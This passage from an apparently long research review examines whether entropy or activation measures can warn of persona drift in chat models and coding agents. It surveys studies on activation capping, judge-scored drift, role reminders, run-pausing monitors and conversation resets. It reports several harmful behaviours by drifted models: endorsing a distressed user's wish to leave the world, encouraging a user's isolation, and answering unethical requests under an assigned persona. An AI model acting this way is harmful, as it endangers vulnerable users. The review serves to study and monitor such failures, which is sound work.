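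Three frontier models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly in coding and writing. They moved much further from the Assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

The meaning of the latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. However, their regressions did not include the earlier position as a predictor, and messages within a conversation tend to be alike, so a slow build-up could still contribute. The messages that pulled models away included emotional disclosures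 and demands that the model reflect on its own workings. Wren's customer makes an emotional disclosure when she mentions her father's death at turn 12, and her question about loneliness at turn 19 comes close to a demand for self-reflection.

Movement along the axis can also reverse. In one case study, Qwen was told in the opening message to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought its position back to the normal range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

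Distance from the Assistant end gives some warning of harmful replies. In a two-turn test, a model answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the second, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon roles gave more harmful answers. The researchers assigned the roles, so the test doesn't show that a model that drifts to the same position is equally risky.

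Lu and colleagues also tried holding the activations in range, which they call activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

*h* is the activation vector at one token, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units of *v*. If the position is 7, nothing changes.

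Capping at several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same scores, so the benefit on new material could be smaller. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Qwen wrote "I will be with you forever" to a user who was cutting off everyone else, but with capping its reply encouraged contact with other people.

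They suggest that position on the axis could serve as a live measure of drift. This would require access to activations, and the evidence so far comes from simulated users and three open-weight models running without reasoning.

### Drift in coding sessions

Coding was one of the stable subjects in those tests, but *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in 57 long sessions that volunteers had recorded while working with coding agents. In these programs, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most were software projects.

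Their method, snapshot-then-probe, puts questions to the model in a side branch, like the one described earlier for semantic entropy, so they can't affect the real session. The full set has 25 questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are we friends?". The main results use five about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For example, an answer that denies having preferences scores high, while one that picks Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scores low.

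A long history might change the answers whatever it contained. Ding and colleagues therefore asked the same questions after an equal length of meaningless filler:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns and measured the gap between each model's score after filler and its score after the session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had gaps of about 0.30 or more. Among the 22 models tested at all twelve points in the session, gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models that answered showed no gap.

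Larger models didn't consistently drift more in these results. Mistral Large had a bigger gap than Mistral Small, but GPT-5-mini had a bigger one than GPT-5. Newer models vary just as much. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16, and GPT-6 had almost no gap.

The drift often appeared early. The table shows the gap for four Claude models at different points in the same session. One user turn in that session covers about eight agent steps on average.

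| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Most of these values have a margin of error of about 0.4, so the small rises after step 25 may be noise. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 showed a gap at the first checkpoint that shrank slightly later. These tests gave the model only a fixed length of recent text, which could have hidden any build-up over the session. When Ding and colleagues repeated the test with full histories, they again found no growth. The gap also did not reliably close when the software replaced old history with a summary.

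Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, so the cause seems to be the kind of text in the context rather than the events of a particular session. The 23 models also all read a transcript that Claude had helped to write, not their own on-policy text. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how far each model drifts over a session of its own.

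The change also affected response length, not only stated preferences. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6 wrote almost 14 times as much after the real session as after filler when the instructions asked for a single command with no introduction. The history made no difference when the instructions specified the exact output.

### Why the coding results differ

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. Llama was stable in coding by either measure. Qwen stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations, but it had a gap of 0.47 on Ding and colleagues' questions, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. Since both studies tested Qwen, the choice of models can't explain their disagreement about it.

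The studies do differ in when they took their measurements. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question. A model can behave like an Assistant while debugging and still name a favourite language when asked. Ding and colleagues also asked the personal question after the filler, so it can't fully explain the gap, but it may reveal a change that doesn't show when the model is asked for code.

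The standards for what counts as drift also differ. A helpful, honest and harmless assistant might reasonably say it prefers Python, but the judge's scale counts that as drift. Direct questions about identity produced an average gap of only 0.09 in six models that clearly drifted elsewhere, so their answers mostly still matched what they were supposed to be.

Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen's activations back towards the Assistant end of the axis after it had drifted. Its position recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. This was not a fair test of capping, because they changed only one layer and Lu and colleagues had found that capping needed several at once. It does show that a model's position on the axis can look normal while a judge still rates its behaviour as drifted.

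### Reminding the model of its role

The largest drift in these studies occurred in an assigned persona. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play students with attention-deficit symptoms in 1,200 conversations. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. At checkpoints every four messages, four judge models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell about 8 points between the first two checkpoints and about 2.4 points per checkpoint after that.

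All the reminders slowed the later decline, but none stopped it:

| Intervention | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| Full persona description again | 35–38% |
| New instruction naming the behaviours that had slipped | 87% |

Leins and colleagues delivered the first two on a fixed schedule in some conversations and only after detecting drift in others. Waiting for drift gave no consistent advantage. This is discouraging for a warning system, whose main use is to signal when to act. But their trigger went off so readily that the models received at least as many reminders as under the fixed schedule, and it responded only to drift that had already happened. An alarm that predicted drift, or avoided many unnecessary reminders, might do better. Given the 87% figure, it would probably also help to report which part of the persona is slipping.

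Ding and colleagues got a stronger effect from a reminder of about 78 tokens, which raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. But the reminder stated that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the judge gave higher scores to answers that denied having them. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as unit conversion, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the recovery came from having a short, disciplined interruption.

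### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has reported a related failure in ChatGPT. In August 2025, its post *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but gives an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages.

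By May 2026, OpenAI had changed its training. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many failures remain. OpenAI describes recognising risk that emerges over time as a long-term challenge.

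OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concerns agents that work alone for hours or days. Its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training them on this skill kept them aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Its purpose is similar to the one proposed for uncertainty, but it checks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. None of this shows that a change of persona caused the failures.

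### Onset and labels

Ordinary users' conversations may fail much less often than these tests suggest. Average answers shifted in 17 of the 23 models, but that doesn't show how many conversations went wrong, and Lu and colleagues chose their subjects in advance. Without knowing how often real conversations fail, an operator can't estimate an alarm's precision.

A coding agent's persona can shift within 25 steps, too soon for the session's own opening to serve as a reliable baseline. Comparing the session with other new conversations would avoid this problem, but it would also pick up harmless differences between users and topics. And if the latest message largely determines how the model replies, there may be nothing to detect until that message arrives. Some of Lu and colleagues' case studies leave more time for a warning. In one, Llama's position fell slowly over the conversation before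 the model endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Researchers also need to know which conversations drifted before they can test any alarm, and the answer depends heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues had five judge models score Claude Sonnet 5's answers, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so the judges disagreed about whether it had drifted at all. They agreed more on comparisons between models, and all five judges' scores showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. With only five answers per condition, two judges disagreed about the direction of Haiku's drift, but with 125 they gave similar gaps of 0.90 and 0.82.

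Leins and colleagues' judges were far more consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 for their combined rating. They had a concrete list of symptoms to look for, and the changes were large. The statistic also doesn't account for some judges being consistently stricter than others, which would matter if researchers used a fixed score to define failure.

Labelling errors can make an alarm look worse or better than it is. With equal numbers of failing and sound conversations, a perfect alarm would have a measured AUROC of only 0.80 if the judge mislabelled one in five of each kind. If a judge marks down chatty replies, and those replies also have higher token entropy, entropy will seem to detect drift even where the persona is intact. Checks that need no judge, such as whether a reply is in French or follows a required format, avoid these errors but cover only the simplest parts of a persona.

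## Why would uncertainty change when a persona slips?

The best reason to expect uncertainty to change when a persona slips comes from experiments on token entropy in chat models. G. and Lindsey found that entropy was three to four times lower on text the model itself had generated (on-policy text) than on other text. It was lowest in the default Assistant persona, and surprising input raised it. Entropy might therefore rise when a persona slips, but details of the experiments also suggest ways it could stay level or fall.

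### Certainty about a model's own text

G. and Lindsey first had five chat models talk with a small model that played the user, starting from 30 open-ended topics. All five had lower entropy on the Assistant's turns than on the user's. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But web pages differ from chat replies in subject, style and format, so the comparison with web pages can't show that authorship matters.

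In a closer comparison, Llama and four other models answered the same 20 simple questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. The researchers then had Llama read all the answers, including its own, one token at a time and recorded the probabilities it gave for each next token. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared as the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or plain text, and the difference was largest in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which has had no chat training, showed almost no difference.

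To check whether Llama simply writes plainer prose than the other models, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's prose were just easier to predict, every model should have had its lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The difference depends heavily on model size. Across eleven models, it was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The paper's abstract gives the three- to fourfold reduction for all sizes, but this comparison doesn't support that for the smallest models. A seed company that ran Wren on a small model might get no signal from this mechanism.

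The effect also depends on how a model was trained. OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has saved versions from each training stage. After training on example conversations, it had lower entropy on its own text only in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended the effect to the other formats, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, widened the gap in entropy. A threshold tuned on one model might therefore not suit another, or even the next version of the same model.

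### Mismatched personas

G. and Lindsey also told all five models to be a pirate, and then a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect isn't limited to the default persona. In another experiment, Llama wrote answers under eight personas and then read every set of answers under each of the eight. Entropy was lowest when the default Assistant read its own answers, slightly higher when another persona read its own, and higher still when one persona read another's.

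The effect of differing personas is the closest evidence here to persona drift, but no persona drifted, because the researchers created each mismatch by changing the system prompt between writing and reading. Wren's system prompt never changes, but by turn 33 the model is reading instructions for plain gardening advice followed by a series of replies about "our garden". That is a kind of mismatch, and it could raise entropy in the same way. It could also have little effect, because the model wrote those replies under the same instructions.

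Drift is usually subtler than a switch from scientist to pirate, too. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had the same Llama model summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each under 22 personas, from librarian to dragon. For each persona, G. calculated

entropy gap = entropy when the Assistant reads the summary − entropy when the persona reads it

The gap tended to be larger for personas whose hidden states were further from the Assistant's, with a correlation of 0.66. It was also larger for summaries that the Assistant was less likely to claim as its own. When G. asked the Assistant who had written the summaries, the answer "me" had an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's. A Wren that grows fond of its customer is probably closer to the librarian than the pirate, so entropy may change little until the verse begins at turn 36.

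Even then, entropy might not rise. G. found that Llama had very low entropy on famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence, although it correctly denied having written them. If Wren's half page of verse were a well-known poem, entropy could fall just as the persona collapsed.

### Surprising input

A model seems to have low entropy on its own text partly because that text lacks surprises. A token's surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token beforehand. A token given a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats.

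To measure the effect, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, added a single token and compared the entropy of the model's next prediction with the entropy before. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

*H* is the entropy before the added token, *S* is the token's surprise and *H*′ is the entropy after it. The slope *a* was similar in every condition, and a token more surprising than expected raised entropy. The constant *β* was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed Llama's hidden states in a direction that tracks surprise, its entropy rose or fell accordingly, which suggests surprise causes the change.

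Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, also affects entropy. At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most likely ones. When the base version of Llama continued web text at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, entropy fell as unsurprising tokens accumulated, and at high temperatures it rose. An operator who runs Wren at a low temperature could therefore see entropy fall over a long reply even if the persona hasn't changed.

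When a model samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals its entropy. This holds in any persona, so under this mechanism a drifting model's own replies can't, on average, supply the extra surprise that would push entropy up. That surprise has to come from text the model didn't write, which in Wren's conversation means the customer's messages.

Entropy might well rise at turn 19, when a question about loneliness follows a long exchange about plants. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determines how a model behaves next, so a surprising message could be a useful warning. But a sudden question about delivery charges might be just as surprising without putting the persona at risk. Entropy could also rise if the operator moved the conversation to a different model, because the new model would be continuing from replies it didn't generate.

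A further experiment concerned what a model is about to write. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a chat model tends to pick the same food each time, and G. and Lindsey argue that it has settled on one before the first word. They then started its answer for it with the words "Haggis is". Over the next 300 tokens or so, its entropy was higher than when the question had been about haggis in the first place. The same happened in all eight subjects they tried, including sports and philosophers. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the abstract, the section's heading and the plotted results agree on a rise.)

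If a persona slipped in a way that conflicted with the model's plan, entropy might rise in the same way. But in gradual drift, the plan may change along with the persona. If the model plans to write something tender and then does so, there is no conflict to raise entropy.

G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts and models well behind the frontier. They don't know how the effect behaves in agents, whose histories mix the model's own text with files and the output of other programs. They also leave open how a model distinguishes its own text from other text, whether by style, by character or by comparison with its plans.

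### A rise that disappears

A model may become less certain while it is between two personas, then be as certain as it was at the start once it has settled into the new one. Suppose software asks Wren "Do you get lonely between conversations?" in a side branch at each of three turns, and samples ten answers each time.

| Turn | Answers "no" | Answers "yes" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
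| 22 | 5 | 5 | 0.69 nats |
| 33 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At turn 33 Wren gives the wrong answer every time, yet its semantic entropy is the same as at turn 5. A monitor that compared only these two turns would detect no change. Kendall's tau over all three turns is 0 because the rise and fall in entropy cancel out. Only the check at turn 22 reveals a problem, 14 turns before the collapse.

The change is obvious from the answers. Luo and Laban repeatedly asked simulated characters about their concerns, emotions and motivation, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the character's original answer. In the example, this distance would be large at turn 33, but it measures how far the answer has moved, not how uncertain the model is.

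Real personas vary their answers, so entropy rarely starts or ends at exactly zero. If *w* is the probability that a reply comes from the new persona, and the two personas never give answers with the same meaning, then

semantic entropy = (1 − *w*) · *H*_old + *w* · *H*_new − [*w* ln *w* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *w*)]

*H*_old and *H*_new are the semantic entropies of each persona on its own. The term in square brackets measures the uncertainty about which persona will answer. It peaks at 0.69 nats when *w* is 0.5 and is zero when *w* is 0 or 1. The table shows three cases in which the old persona has an entropy of 0.30 nats.

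| Entropy of the new persona | Before drift | Halfway | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

Entropy peaks halfway through the change in all three cases, but its final level depends on how varied the new persona is. A monitor that treats high entropy as a warning would score the first case as an improvement. If the persona changes between one turn and the next, there may be no halfway stage to observe.

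The peak would barely raise average token entropy, because averaging dilutes it. Even if Wren's model made a new choice between the two personas in each of ten sentences, the average over a 200-token reply would rise by at most 0.035 nats. By comparison, a large model's own text and other models' text differed by 0.1 to 0.4 nats. A clear rise in the average would therefore need another cause, such as a surprising message or a new persona with more varied wording.

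### Settling into a role

Some evidence suggests that a model adjusts to a new role very quickly. G. asked Llama what it thinks about when it looks at the stars at night, using system prompts that made it a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then ran each answer back through Llama twice, once under the role's own prompt and once under a prompt for "a helpful assistant". Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt, but the ratio was smaller by token 80.

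G. speculates that the model starts by expecting the Assistant and shifts its expectations towards the role as evidence accumulates. Eighty tokens is less than half of a typical reply from Wren, so if a model adjusts to its own drifting replies at a similar speed, much of the mismatch could fade before the customer writes her next message. Chakrabarti found that entropy similarly jumped at the first false claim and then quickly fell.

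The measurements have a flaw, however. Surprise at the very first token was between 15 and 22 nats, even under the role's own prompt. A surprise of 15 nats means a probability of about one in 3 million, and a model would almost never open its own reply with a token that unlikely. The high values may come from the way the text was prepared for scoring. They also affect the later figures, because G. plotted a running average from the first token onward. A first value of 15 adds 0.75 nats to the average at token 20 but only 0.19 at token 80. If the two prompts gave different first values, some of the narrowing comes from the averaging itself. With only three roles and one question, the result supports the idea that the model adjusts quickly but doesn't establish how quickly.

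### Vocabulary in long debates

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* records a different kind of entropy turn by turn in long conversations. It studied 20-turn debates between pairs of models on 20 controversial subjects, with one model assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. From the first turn to the last, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, while hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model told to oppose the position, growing agreement can be a form of persona drift.

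Over the same turns, the models' vocabulary narrowed and they repeated more of their earlier wording. A score for word sequences shared between consecutive turns, where 1 means identical text, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models. It rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. But consecutive turns did not become more similar in meaning, and in several cases they became less similar. The debates also kept moving away from their opening subject.

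When each of the eight models debated a copy of itself, the final turns of debates on different subjects became more alike in meaning for three models and less alike for the other five. Narrower vocabulary therefore doesn't reliably show that a conversation is converging on a single idea.

The study calculated vocabulary diversity as word-frequency entropy. This uses the same formula as token entropy, but *p* is a word's share of the finished text rather than the probability the model gave it. The two can differ completely. If a model recites the alphabet, it uses 26 letters once each, for a word-frequency entropy of ln 26, or 3.26 nats. Its predictive entropy is almost zero, because each letter is easy to predict from the last. If the model is asked to name one flower and gives 20 flowers equal probability, its predictive entropy is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, but its one-word reply has a word-frequency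 entropy of zero.

Word-frequency entropy also tends to fall when replies get shorter, since a short reply has room for fewer different words, so it can't be used as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The repetition does suggest that predictive entropy might fall as these debates settle into agreement, because text that repeats earlier phrases is usually easier to predict. If so, a drop in predictive entropy would be the warning sign for this kind of drift.

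### A published warning threshold

Shigemura (2025) states an explicit early-warning threshold in *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation*. Using ChatGPT's website on a phone, Shigemura gave the model strings of random characters and had it write short texts, mostly in Japanese, from which a persona was supposed to emerge. Shigemura sorts 152 cycles of writing and feedback into four states called static, resonance, collapse and re-stabilization. Collapse here means fragmented, repetitive writing, so it overlaps only partly with persona collapse.

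According to the paper, a text with an entropy below 3.5 bits has a more than 70% chance of leading to collapse in the next cycle. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) The formula it gives for this probability is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(5.2 − 1.8*H*))

where *H* is the entropy in bits. But this makes collapse more likely as entropy rises, which is the reverse of the stated warning. The table applies the formula to the threshold and to the average entropy that Shigemura reports for each state. The last column shows the result with the sign of the exponent reversed, in case the problem is a misprint.

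| | Entropy in bits | Chance of collapse, as printed | With the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 4.91 | 97% | 3% |
| Static | 4.82 | 97% | 3% |
| Re-stabilization | 4.67 | 96% | 4% |
| Warning threshold | 3.50 | 75% | 25% |
| Collapse | 3.12 | 60% | 40% |

As printed, the formula gives ordinary static texts a 97% chance of collapse. Reversing the sign puts the states in the right order, but then the chance of collapse at the threshold is only 25%. It reaches 70% only when entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, well below the average for texts that have already collapsed.

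In the paper's cycle, resonance comes just before collapse, but its average entropy doesn't differ significantly from that of the static state. Average entropy is low only during collapse, so on these figures the threshold could at best detect a collapse already under way.

Shigemura's "token entropy" is also word-frequency entropy, calculated from the finished text. Any reply with eleven or fewer different words falls below 3.5 bits, so Wren would set off the alarm by writing "Yes, water them in the morning."

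The worked examples also give little confidence in this threshold, which is too unreliable to use for an alarm. Two of them first give an entropy higher than the maximum possible for the words in the text, though both values were later revised. The example of a collapsed text is hypothetical, and its heading describes it as high-entropy even though its entropy is lower than that of the static example.

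### The missing direct test

A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that directly tests whether token or semantic entropy predicts persona drift during a conversation, though it may have missed one. The closest studies either track a persona through a conversation using another measure or measure entropy in a different setting.

| Study | What changes | What the researchers measured |
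|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | persona, in coding sessions | a judge's scores for test answers |
| Luo and Laban | persona, in simulated dialogues | distance in meaning from the first answers |
| Lu and colleagues | persona, in simulated chats | position of the model's hidden states |
| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | style and stance, in debates | word-frequency entropy, repetition and meaning |
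| G. and Lindsey | persona, switched by the researchers | token entropy |
| Khalid and colleagues | grasp of a task given piecemeal | change in token entropy from turn to turn |

Lu and colleagues' conversations would suit a direct test. Their models are open-weight, so researchers could compare the token entropy of each reply with the position of the hidden states at the same turn. The therapy and philosophy conversations would provide examples of drift, and the stable coding conversations would show how often entropy gives a false alarm. Some of the writing conversations start further from the Assistant and then move back towards it, so they would show whether entropy changes in the same way when a persona recovers.

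## Does uncertainty rise before a conversation or task fails?

Most tests of uncertainty as a warning use tasks instead of personas, because failure is easy to label when a task has a right answer. The results conflict. When Khalid and colleagues restarted conversations after each jump in token entropy, models' scores rose by more than half on average. But in *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty was a weak predictor of whether a research agent would fail until the agent had almost finished.

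### Instructions in pieces

Khalid and colleagues built on a finding from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into small pieces, called shards, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting must then correct its answer to five.

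Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. The wording of the pieces doesn't explain the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when all the pieces arrived in a single message.

Splitting an instruction into shards, given over several turns, mainly made models less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (its 90th-percentile score) with its bad ones (its 10th). With shards, the good runs scored 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This is encouraging for an entropy monitor, since entropy is most likely to reveal failures that depend on random sampling. However, a gap of around 30 points remained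 in two models even at a temperature of 0, where sampling is almost deterministic.

The models tended to propose full answers too early and then build on their own mistakes. Wren could do the same while keeping its persona, for example by forgetting that a customer's greenhouse is unheated.

### Restarting after a jump in entropy

When average token entropy rises by more than a threshold from one reply to the next, ERGO has the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as a single prompt. The model then answers that prompt in a new conversation, without its earlier replies, and continues from there.

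Khalid and colleagues set each model's threshold according to its ability, using about 80 shards from maths questions that they kept out of the test. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of such questions when it sees them whole, so its threshold was the 90th percentile of the entropy changes, which meant that about one maths turn in ten would cause a reset. There is no particular reason why the share of confusing turns should match the share of questions a model gets wrong, but this rule avoided tuning on the test questions. They kept each model's threshold the same for all five tasks: writing code, database queries, API calls and table captions, and solving maths problems.

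The scores below are averages over the five tasks, calculated from the published results for each task.

| Model | Threshold | Shards per reset | Score without resets | Score with resets | Score with all shards in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 5 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 | 0.10 | 7 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 29 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 38 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
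| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 51 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

The average gain across the 25 combinations of model and task was 56.6%. The average score rose from about 43 to 67 out of 100, close to the 69 that these models reach when they receive all the shards at once. Captions improved least, and Llama's captions got slightly worse.

### Does the timing matter?

Resets triggered by entropy can raise the success rate substantially even if entropy doesn't identify the right moments to reset. Suppose 40 of 100 conversations are heading for failure, and a reset rescues half of the failing conversations it is applied to and never does any harm. An alarm that goes off in 50 conversations at random will reset about 20 failing ones and rescue about 10, raising the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

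Resets seem to help on this kind of task almost regardless of when they happen. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the final turn of difficult conversations from Laban and colleagues' collection. A separate analysis step checked the earlier replies against the user's messages and triggered a reset if it found a problem. This raised the coding score from 15.8% to 64.4%. But the check found a problem on 94% to 99% of the turns it covered, so it was barely selective. On three of the four tasks, deleting all the model's earlier replies without any trigger did even better.

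Deleting replies can also erase the results of an agent's earlier actions, because in tasks that use tools, those results may exist only in the agent's side of the conversation. In the same research, deleting that side in such tasks cut every model's score to 0%.

Resets also differ in what they remove. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studies users who push a model towards a wrong answer. It distinguishes asking the model to reset, which leaves the pressure in the history, from deleting the history or replacing it with a neutral summary. ERGO's reset keeps the content of the user's messages, so with Wren it would carry the customer's grief into the new conversation but drop the replies about "our garden".

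Khalid and colleagues compared entropy with other ways of timing a reset, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks with 50 questions each. On database queries, ERGO gained 40.0 points, and a reset after every fifth shard gained 26.1, but ERGO reset 96 times and the fixed schedule only 44, so the fixed schedule gained more per reset. The API-call result is better evidence for entropy, because ERGO used fewer resets than either alternative and still gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random timing. But with 50 questions and three runs of each, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

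The GPT models' gains also seem too large for how rarely they reset. GPT-4o reset once every 51 shards, or once every eight or nine conversations, since a question has about six shards. A reset can rescue only the conversation in which it happens, which would limit the gain to about 12 points, but GPT-4o gained almost 23. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini show the same mismatch. Resets may be much more frequent on some tasks than the average across tasks. The comparison may also be off because Khalid and colleagues took the no-reset scores from Laban and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those conversations.

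Extra attempts could also explain some of the improvement. Llama scored 52.0 on coding with resets but 21.2 when it received all the shards at once, so the resets must have done more than restore lost information. A run counted as a success as soon as any turn contained a correct answer, and each reset may have given the model another try.

Other checks are more favourable to ERGO. Resetting Llama after every rise in entropy, however small, did no better than using the chosen threshold and sometimes did worse. In Phi-4, changes in entropy had almost no correlation with changes in reply length (−0.08, or −0.01 by rank), so entropy wasn't simply a stand-in for length. Khalid and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the other models or test whether the content of the new message explained the jumps in entropy. It might, because surprising input raises entropy and every shard adds something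 new.

ERGO reports no AUROC, false-alarm rate or lead time. These would be hard to calculate from its conversations, because after a reset nobody can tell whether the original conversation would have failed. A direct test would record entropy without triggering resets, then compare it between the conversations that failed and those that didn't.

### Uncertainty in research agents

Li, Yu and colleagues measured how prediction changes over time. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, three sets of hard questions. Two sets, one in English and one in Chinese, required long web searches, and the third contained expert-level academic questions. Each model worked as an agent that could search the web and read pages up to 80 times, and it attempted every question eight times. At each step, the researchers recorded the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100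 and four measures based on token probabilities, including entropy.

At the end of a run, the last stated confidence distinguished failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70. An alarm that went off at the halfway point whenever confidence was below 80% would have had a precision of 68%, compared with 62% for flagging every run. A live monitor would have a further disadvantage, because the halfway point isn't known while a run is in progress.

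Entropy was less useful than stated confidence, even at the end of a run, and whether failed runs had higher or lower entropy depended on the model. On the English web questions, average entropy over the whole run had an AUROC of 0.74 for one Qwen model but 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose failed runs tended to have lower entropy. Using high entropy as a warning would be worse than guessing on DeepSeek's runs.

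Li, Yu and colleagues trained several classifiers on all five signals, and none beat stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest value, raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. Combining signals can reduce noise, but all five describe what the agent is doing now, so they lack the information needed to predict an outcome that depends on something the agent hasn't tried yet.

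### Path switching

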